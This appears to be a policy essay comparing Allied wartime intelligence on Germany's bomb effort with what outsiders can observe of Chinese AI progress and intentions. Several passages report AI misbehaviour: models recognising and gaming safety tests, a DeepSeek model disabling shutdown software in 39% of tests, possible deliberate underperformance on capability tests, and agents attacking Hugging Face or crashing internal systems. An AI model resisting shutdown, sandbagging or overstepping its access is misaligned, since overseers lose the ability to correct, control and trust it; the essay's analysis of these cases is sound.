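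Groves later drew a false lesson from the German case. He argued that because an industrial power like Germany could not build a bomb, the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build one, but it took four.

### What Germany knew of the American project

Otto Hahn had also noticed the silence. At Farm Hall in 1945 he remarked that no British or American paper on uranium fission had appeared since January 1940. In 1964 he wrote that he and his colleagues had concluded from the end of publication that scientists abroad were working in secret, but had not expected a bomb before the end of the war. If his memory was accurate, he made the same inference as Flerov. He could not infer from the silence how many people the secret work employed.

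German intelligence learned little about the American program. Wellerstein finds a few scraps of information in the Farm Hall transcripts, such as a report to Heisenberg from a contact in Switzerland that the Americans had built a new heavy-water plant. Walther Gerlach, who administered the German project, called all the information he had received absurd. In February 1945 the FBI intercepted technical questions that Germany had sent to a supposed agent whose radio the bureau controlled. The Germans wanted to know where the Americans were making heavy water, which laboratories worked with large amounts of uranium, and how these laboratories protected their staff from neutrons. They did not ask about separating uranium-235. The United States was already running huge reactors at Hanford, which used graphite instead of heavy water.

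One warning did reach Heisenberg, in the summer of 1944. An aide to Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, asked him about a report from Lisbon that the Americans would drop an atomic bomb on Dresden within six weeks unless Germany sought peace. Heisenberg later remembered answering that this was extremely unlikely, because building a bomb would take an enormous industrial effort that he could not imagine the Americans had made. At Farm Hall he told the story in different ways, once claiming he had flatly called it impossible.

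The rumor may have been a garbled version of a deception. Wellerstein explains that Groves wrote a false message that June for captured German agents who had come through Portugal. His security staff wanted to report that there was no atomic work and that the physicists were working on something else, probably radar. Groves preferred to admit to a small academic effort, and he named universities and people with no connection to the project. Wellerstein's only evidence linking the message to the rumor is that the dates and places match. He adds that the minimized account might have raised more suspicion, since Heisenberg would have wondered why Fermi and Bethe were not on the list.

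Heisenberg and his colleagues assumed that nobody else could do during the war what they could not, much as Urey had judged the Germans by American progress. According to Time, Goudsmit told a Senate hearing that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and that the Allies were even further from success. The Germans expected the victors to want their reactor research and did not try to find out whether this was realistic. By Goudsmit's account, Rosbaud asked Gerlach in February 1945 whether he had considered that American, British or Russian scientists might know more than he did. Gerlach still believed that German work on heavy water would be valuable to the Allies.

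## What can be seen of Chinese and American AI progress

Anyone with enough computing power can test a leading Chinese AI model today, whereas no outsider could test what German physicists had achieved in 1942. This is possible because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. These companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) with GLM, Alibaba with many of its Qwen models and the phone maker Xiaomi with MiMo. These open-weight models are the best reason to think that the United States would not repeat its mistake about Germany. But outsiders can test only what a company has finished and chosen to release. They know much less about unreleased models, the size of the Chinese effort and what Beijing intends.

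### How an outsider tests a Chinese model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes tests of Chinese models. So does the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In April 2026 CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The method has four steps:

1. Testers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. CAISI used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
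2. They give American models the same tasks.
3. They combine the results into one score per model, using a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model gains more from solving a task that most others fail.
4. They look for the American model with a similar score and count the months since its release.

On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3 to 1, a 75% chance, and GPT-5.5 has odds of about 13 to 1, a 93% chance. GPT-5 was the American model closest to DeepSeek V4, so CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

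DeepSeek's own figures put the same model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

### What can distort the result

One possible reason for the difference is that companies train on test questions. Public benchmarks circulate on the internet, so a model may have seen the answers even if its makers didn't intend it. CAISI therefore included tests whose questions are not public, such as PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, they scored 44% and 60%.

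This drop may be a sign of training on the public test, or PortBench may be harder and so better at separating strong models from weaker ones. CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, suggest the second explanation. Its score fell by almost the same amount, from 73% on the public test to 41% on PortBench. A private test protects against memorized answers, but a low score on it does not prove that a company cheated on the public one.

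Easy tests also make a gap look small, because a few percentage points can hide a large difference in ability when every strong model gets nearly full marks. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the best Chinese models trail their American rivals by around 3%, the lowest figure on record. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but the figure may still be accurate. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 scored 96%, although CAISI put the Chinese model eight months behind overall.

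The choice of tests can also make Chinese models appear further behind. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the company changed its method in autumn 2026 and that Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests. Anyone comparing the index before and after the change could mistake part of the difference for a slowdown in Chinese progress.

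Testers must also choose each model's instructions, the software tools it can use, and how many tokens (small pieces of text) it may read and write during a task. CAISI says its scores on the public software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices.

*A joint test of hacking ability*

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the effect of these choices most clearly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their results on 23 July, before the company was due to publish the weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the two strongest completed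 the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

In another test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the browser test. The simulated network had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This is the right comparison for judging which country's developers are ahead, but it overstates the difference between what ordinary users can do with the models, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop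 it from attempting the attacks.

Even careful tests of one model can produce different lags. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in general ability to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, and in hacking ability to one from February 2026, a lag of four months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also matched it with the February model on narrow hacking tasks, but on another measure matched it with a model from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

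*Copying from American models*

A company can improve its own model by training it on another model's answers, a method called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. According to Tom's Hardware, several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation.

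Outsiders find it hard to prove such copying from the finished model. The security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Axios reported no proof, and Z.ai did not respond to its request for comment.

A capability test is still valid for a model trained by distillation, because the copied ability is real, but the result is a poor guide to how fast the company could advance alone. A laboratory that depends on the outputs of American models can follow closely without being able to overtake them, and it may fall further behind if it loses access. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, at about the same time as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. If Chinese progress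 slows, analysts will have trouble telling which measure caused it.

*Models that notice the test*

Some models can detect when someone is testing them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting tests to doing so at nearly the American level. During one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro described the scenario as probably fictional.

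This matters most for tests of behavior. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 such tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognize the tests, so it might act differently in normal use. A model could in principle also fail a capability test deliberately to hide an ability, which would make its score too low.

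### What papers and prices leave out

Fangcun tested DeepSeek's model through the company's public interface for developers, which is also how outsiders test models whose weights are not public. Users of a paid service can see what a model can do, but they see only the version on sale, and the company can change the model behind it.

A low price could mean that a model is efficient or that its developer is selling at a loss. A report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, found that Chinese models cost as little as one seventeenth as much as comparable American ones, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). When CAISI measured the cost of completing its benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses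 with help from state investors and subsidized computing.

Chinese laboratories also publish technical papers explaining their methods and sometimes their failures. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched these papers for accidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He found agents that had used network access left open and some that had crashed a company's internal systems. None of the papers reported an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment or harming another organization.

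That silence is weak evidence of safety, because Chinese law requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says many laboratories also withhold details of their safety tests. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results available by the day of release. SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may run tests without publishing the results.

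### Chips, buildings and electricity

Outsiders can learn little from a finished model about the effort that produced it, so they have to track the resources that went into it, above all advanced chips. China still struggles to make these chips in large numbers.

Foreign sales and export licenses give some idea of how many chips China can buy, but they are less useful for chips that Chinese companies rent in other Asian countries or that China makes itself. When Washington tightened the rental rules, Zhipu had to delay its next models, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, so foreign sales records will cover less of its supply.

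Data centers are harder to hide. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, that a national superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret. It also argues that such a project would look very different from civilian AI, and that this difference would help inspectors verify an agreement.

The point about scale is more convincing than the one about appearance. A satellite can photograph a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what its chips are computing. The same data center could serve chatbot customers one month and train a secret model the next.

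Changes in training are making AI progress harder to observe. Post-training is the further training of a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. Much of this training has the model attempt tasks repeatedly, which from outside looks like ordinary customer use.

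Electricity is an even poorer guide to AI progress. China generates about twice as much as the United States, and its industry uses almost two thirds of that. A secret project could go unnoticed in such a large total, as Vannevar Bush feared in 1942 that a German uranium plant might. Qian adds that plentiful power does not make up for missing chips. Estimates based on power stations would probably overstate China's strength.

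An analyst who knew the exact number of Chinese chips would still need to know how well engineers used them and for what purpose.

### What Beijing can see of the leader

American companies sell access to most of their models but rarely publish the weights of their strongest ones. In 2026 they began to restrict access. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but let only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities.

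The US government went further in June and ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Nairametrics' *China moves to restrict global access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but Mythos stayed available only to selected American organizations, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

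Chinese researchers therefore cannot examine the best American models the way American researchers can examine the best open Chinese ones, but they can still learn a lot from published reports. The joint report on Kimi K3 included scores for American models with their safeguards off, which no Chinese tester could have obtained through a normal account. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published accounts of their agents' attacks on other companies. The Chinese government may know more about safety problems at American laboratories than the American government knows about those at Chinese laboratories.

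Outsiders can also learn about a withheld model from its published work. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Mathematicians anywhere can check the proofs and judge the model's ability in their field, but they cannot find out how often it failed, how much each proof cost or how good it is at anything else.

Chinese officials have reacted to Mythos much as the Allies reacted to German secrecy. They fear the United States could use Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, has called for a Chinese equivalent.

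Withholding models also affects American estimates of the gap, because CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 compared the two countries' best publicly released models. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the true American lead is larger than the chart shows. But such a chart could overstate the lead if China starts hiding its best models.

### Whether Chinese laboratories are closing up

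In the summer of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models. The talks, reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), covered both open-weight and closed models. Officials also considered treating leaks of AI technology as a national security crime. Nairametrics reported that the limits might apply only to future models and that it was unclear whether they would take effect.

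The Chinese government has already acted against some companies that moved abroad. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, and it later tightened its rules on foreign deals involving Chinese technology and data.

Z.ai became more cautious with GLM-5.3 but still published it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners and then published the weights under a license that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It later took down its public list of security flaws the model had found and said that future findings would go through state databases.

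These steps are weak evidence of a sprint, because a government might restrict powerful hacking tools out of worry about crime or because Washington has just restricted American ones. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see the level of secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. The evidence would be stronger if several leading companies stopped publishing weights and papers within a few months of each other and the government also limited their researchers' travel.

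Such a change would be easy to notice because the 857 releases counted by SemiAnalysis give analysts a detailed record of what is normal for Chinese companies. The Allies had no such baseline for Germany. Analysts could see within months that a company's releases had dropped off, though they would still have to work out whether it was hiding a breakthrough, short of chips or protecting a product.

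### How a hidden sprint might come to light

The table compares what the Allies could watch in Germany with what outsiders can watch in China. The times are rough estimates because nobody has yet had to detect a secret AI sprint.

| Evidence | Germany, 1942 | China, 2026 | How soon a sprint might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology itself | Nothing to test | Released models | Days or weeks after release, but not before |
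| Publications | Physics journals | Papers, model releases | After some months of unusual silence |
| Scientists | Addresses, lecture lists | Hiring, moves between employers | Months, if many change jobs |
| Key materials | Uranium, heavy water | Advanced chips | Months for imports, longer for Chinese-made chips |
| Large sites | No bomb plants to find | Data centers | During construction, but not if an existing center changes use |
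| Electricity | Too much spare power to be useful | Too much other demand to be useful | Probably never |
| The decision | Known to a few officials and scientists | Probably known to a few officials and executives | Only through a leak, a spy or its consequences |

Outsiders would probably notice a Chinese program before it was finished if it needed vast new data centers, but they could easily miss one that took over existing centers and kept its models private. The first visible effects of such a takeover might be small, such as poorer service for paying customers or a delayed release, and a chip shortage could cause the same problems.

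AI is harder to watch than the bomb mainly because China already has data centers, engineers and capable models for commercial reasons, whereas a German bomb program would have needed plants with no civilian use. Observers therefore can't infer a sprint from finding these resources, or rule one out because they haven't found a separate secret site.

A Chinese sprint would need more scientists as well as chips. Qian reports that 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, and that DeepSeek had about one twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. A large return of researchers to China would stand out against these figures, but a transfer of staff between Chinese companies would be much less obvious.

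### Proposals for watching more closely

The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese model release. It would check, among other things, how easily attackers could get around a model's safeguards or take control of an agent built on it. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, and the joint test of Kimi K3 took a week and covered only hacking. A three-day assessment would have to rely on a few prepared tests, so a fuller one should follow before anyone uses the results to estimate the gap between the countries.

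The House committees recommend finding out where American companies use Chinese models and sharing more information about threats. They say that GLM's safeguards can be removed with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and that it is no longer safe to assume China is six months behind in hacking. Their main evidence is an American developer's claim in September 2026 that GLM could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Z.ai, and few outsiders can check the comparison because most have no access to Mythos Preview.

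Both proposals concentrate on released models, which outsiders can already test. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield calls for more research on how to detect the start of a sprint. He points to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research institute that has studied both the chip supply chain and where Chinese doctoral students go after graduating. Much of this work uses public sources. Spies could add information about decisions, though an agent's report can be as hard to confirm as Rosbaud's was.

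Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government AGI project develop technology to verify compliance with international limits on AI, possibly including controls built into the chips. Inspectors might then learn how a data center uses its chips, which satellite photographs cannot show. Unlike the other methods, this one would need China's consent, and the United States would presumably have to open its own data centers in return.

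## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Americans who say that China is racing may mean that China wants to lead in AI, that Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese state is sprinting to build superintelligence. Only the last would resemble what the Allies feared from Germany, and it is the hardest to support. Officials seldom specify which claim they mean. In clips played on *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institute, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China second and "trailing substantially."

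| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead in AI | Official targets, subsidies, help for chipmakers | Shrinking budgets |
| Chinese companies want to build AGI | Founders' stated goals, spending on ever larger models | Companies giving up on general models |
| The Chinese state is sprinting to superintelligence | A single program with very large funds, chips moved into a few huge clusters, new secrecy | Money and chips spread over many uses, continued publication |

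Few people dispute that China wants to lead in AI. The 2017 plan set that goal for 2030, and the state has financed chipmakers through its "big funds" since 2014. Xi Jinping has told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI is a strategic technology that will transform science and industry. He did not mention AGI, according to a High Capacity newsletter article reposted on Personal Learnings.

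### Founders who want AGI

*An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, stages a debate between two imaginary characters, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer's best evidence comes from the founders of Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years," and Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wants his company to lead the world.

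Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a commercial reason for making AGI the company's ultimate goal. He argued that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a technology that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence, though the headline it cites mentions only AGI.

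Other executives are less convinced. Robin Li of Baidu said that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. The startup 01.AI has backed away from building foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots.

Founders also have an incentive to exaggerate, because a grand goal attracts researchers and investors. By early 2025 the goal had not attracted much money. Alibaba had invested $1 billion in Moonshot, while Microsoft had spent $14 billion on OpenAI. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no major Chinese AI startup was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion. Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns.

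The claim about companies is still well supported for at least several of the strongest ones. It would matter even if Beijing had no program of its own, because a private company could build AGI and the government could then take control of it. But the claim does not show that the government shares the founders' goal.

### What officials mean by the term

The Politburo first used the term AGI at a meeting in the spring of 2023, where it stressed the importance of developing AGI. The Believer thinks its members must have meant human-level AI, because everyone was talking about it after the release of ChatGPT. The Skeptic answers that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". A few months later, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily referred to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI.

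The way the bureaucracy carried out the instruction supports the Skeptic's view. The industry ministry made AGI one focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects it described aimed at data centers with 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced AGI programs, but these emphasized uses such as healthcare, city management and self-driving cars.

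Some evidence suggests that China is racing. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak to strong AI. He called the technology a "strategic commanding height in great power competition." Rendall and colleagues think China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public." But they also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

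Gao's views may not be typical. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* for The Wire China in 2025. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and think current methods are promising but probably inadequate. They also find it unclear whether the top leaders want AGI.

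These beliefs matter because a leadership that doubted them would have much less reason to spend heavily on a sprint. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that anyone who expects a decisive lead from AI must assume, among other things, that AI can speed up AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that such a point exists.

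### The AI Plus plan

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan issued in August 2025, is about using the technology. It is named after Internet Plus, a 2015 program. According to Minval's account of the *Foreign Policy* article, the plan sets a target of 70% "penetration" for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is unclear what the percentages measure, so China could probably claim success under several definitions. The plan does not directly mention AGI, according to the High Capacity article.

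Later targets are more concrete. In January 2026 the government set 2027 targets of 1,000 AI agents for industry, 500 ways of using them and 1,000 companies to serve as examples for others. The research firm IDC estimated that nearly half of Chinese industrial firms were using specialized models or agents by mid-2025. Chinese factories also installed 354,000 industrial robots that year, more than the rest of the world combined.

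China could pursue AI Plus and also sprint toward AGI in secret, but the two would compete for chips, since a chip running a quality-control system in Guangdong can't train a frontier model at the same time. AI Plus is therefore some evidence against a sprint, and stronger evidence than a speech, because it affects where scarce resources go.

DeepSeek's success did not obviously change this emphasis. Within weeks of releasing the model that caused the "Sputnik moment" in Washington, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi. The Believer takes the meetings as serious state recognition. The Skeptic notes that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Liang reportedly discussed the government's annual work report with the premier, and the finished report promised to apply large models widely rather than to start an AGI project.

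### Money and chips

In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a five-year AI program worth 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion), the largest sum in the Believer's case. Every major ministry concerned attended the launch, and the bank's chairman called AI a pillar of national security.

The bank's program comes to $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year that Stargate's backers intended to spend on computing. China's GDP is roughly $19 trillion, so the program takes about 0.15% of GDP, well under half of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The money has to cover robotics, drones, biotechnology and new materials as well as chips and data centers. The Skeptic adds that Chinese state banks avoid risky research. However, one bank's program is not all of Chinese state spending, and the bank's chairman named large computing centers as a priority.

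Private spending showed a similar gap. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That averages $17.5 billion a year, a third of what Google spent in 2024. These figures are from early 2025, and current budgets might compare differently.

The two sides disagree most about chips. The Believer argues that China has not built clusters of 100,000 chips because American export controls prevent it from doing so, in which case their absence is not evidence about China's aims. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several such clusters, but that they sit in many small and often underused data centers.

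Chip counts can mislead because weaker chips do less work. But a government racing to build AGI would probably still start by moving chips from idle data centers to busy ones. China hasn't done this. That is better evidence that it isn't racing than its low chip total, which export controls could explain.

The state's support for chipmakers is harder to interpret. The third round of the Big Fund, which invests in the chip industry, was worth $47 billion. China would want its own chips if it were racing to superintelligence, but also if it only wanted secure supplies for its phones, cars and missiles.

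China's response to American chips is more revealing. The United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 processor to China, but Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, said in July 2026 that Beijing doesn't really want to buy American chips. He thinks Chinese officials expect AI to develop slowly enough that they can wait for domestic chips, even if Alibaba and ByteDance suffer in the meantime. Leaders who expected superintelligence within two or three years would be foolish to refuse the American chips, unless they feared Washington would cut off the supply once they depended on it. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that a US government determined to win a race would hardly allow the sales.

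### Whether openness is sincere

Chinese companies still publish the weights of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the state considers those models decisive weapons. A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Developers downloaded GLM-5.3 more than 1.4 million times from the Hugging Face platform and released about 80 modified versions in little over a month, according to Minval.

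Xi personally backed this policy in July 2026, in his first appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* describes a speech that strongly favored open source and also called for monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. Aqib Zakaria, one of the writers, thinks these positions are consistent if Beijing sees AI as a normal technology like the internet, which should spread widely and have good cybersecurity.

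Schneider warned against taking the speech at face value. It reminded him of Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, where Xi promised openness shortly before China began a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. He also thinks Beijing could change its mind quickly if a Chinese model proved as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos.

A New York Times column from the same month, which IPG-Journal published in German, gives a more cynical explanation. The columnist had suspected that China gave its models away because it was behind. Free models undercut American companies' profits and win friends abroad. If someone used one to cause a disaster, American companies might suffer most, because the American public is already wary of AI. If China took the lead, it might start guarding its best models as state secrets.

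If this theory is right, China will become less open as it catches up. Kimi K3 was an early test because it came close to the American models. Moonshot still planned to publish it, which made the columnist somewhat more inclined to believe that Beijing was sincere. But the Ministry of Commerce held talks that summer about restricting foreign access to top models, which supports the theory. K3 had not overtaken the American models, so the real test has not yet happened.

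China's calls for global governance are weaker evidence that it isn't racing than its open models are. In February 2025 Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and that July Li Qiang announced an action plan for global AI governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think these steps show that China sincerely wants to cooperate. But international limits on AI would restrict the leader more than a follower, so a country that was behind and secretly racing to catch up would also have good reason to ask for them.

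Domestic regulation has the same limitation. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public. The Skeptic concludes that Beijing is willing to sacrifice speed for control, but the delay in release need not have slowed the training of better models.

### Could Beijing be hiding a sprint?

A state that is behind may want to hide its aims. If Beijing announced a race to superintelligence, Washington could respond by spending more and tightening chip controls. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition," but the Believer dismissed this as diplomatic talk meant to avoid frightening Americans.

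This is a fair objection to evidence from speeches. China would probably make such statements whether or not it was racing, so they should barely change anyone's estimate. The objection is weaker against the scattered chips, the published weights and the reluctance to buy Nvidia's processors, because a state that did all of this to hide a race to AGI would slow its own progress. Countries that are behind also don't always hide their efforts; Khrushchev claimed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles when it was behind.

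Secret work on AI almost certainly exists in the Chinese government, but it could be much smaller than an all-out effort to build AGI. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, found guidance from October 2025 in which the internet regulator tells agencies not to put secrets into AI models that are not approved to handle them. She infers that some models are approved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* cites Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, as saying that China's armed forces also want AI to help them make decisions faster than an enemy. That is a reason to buy AI for command and targeting, which does not require superintelligence.

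The Believer could also point to "two bombs, one satellite", the state effort that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. Xi likes to invoke it, so the country has a model for a crash program and a leader who admires it. ChinaTalk looked for a similar mobilization around AGI and found none. It concluded that the Skeptic had the stronger case, but noted that it had studied China's intentions and not whether China could succeed.

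Rendall and colleagues reached the same conclusion in October 2026. Their paper relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, ChinaTalk and *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 article by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, so it is not an independent check on the earlier work. Much of the evidence it cites about Beijing also dates from 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, arguing that people and organizations tied to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to build AGI. He may be right about where the story came from, but it could still be true even if the people who created it stood to gain from it.

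On this evidence, a Chinese state sprint in 2026 looks unlikely, mainly because no mobilization is visible. The chance is still not negligible, mainly because outsiders know little about what Xi and his closest advisers privately believe.

### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

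The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology as a whole "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese accounts in English have continued to refer to AI. The new term is a poor guide to what either country is building, and someone who reads that Beijing has agreed to discuss superintelligence could easily mistake the wording for a change in China's aims.

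In a November speech, Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A warning channel would be useful to both countries even if they were racing. Sharing test methods would be a stronger sign of restraint if China had to reveal what its unreleased models could do.

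On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI safety (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The chip dispute remained unresolved, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

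After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Even if both sides keep it, it covers only how armed forces use AI, not how capable the systems become.

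China's reaction to the newest American models is consistent with this mixed evidence. Xi endorsed open source even after Mythos raised alarm among Chinese officials about hacking. So far, that alarm has not led to any visible program to build superintelligence.

### How the possible mistake differs from 1942

In 1942 the Allies were wrong about whether Germany had a bomb program. Nobody could make that mistake about Chinese AI, because Chinese laboratories sell products and trail the American leaders by months. But Americans may be wrong about the Chinese government's aims and urgency.

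DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are trying to build AGI with their own money, so even with proof that the Chinese government is not racing to build it, the United States would still have to decide how much the companies' success would matter. In the German case, proof that there was no production program would have meant that there was no rival.

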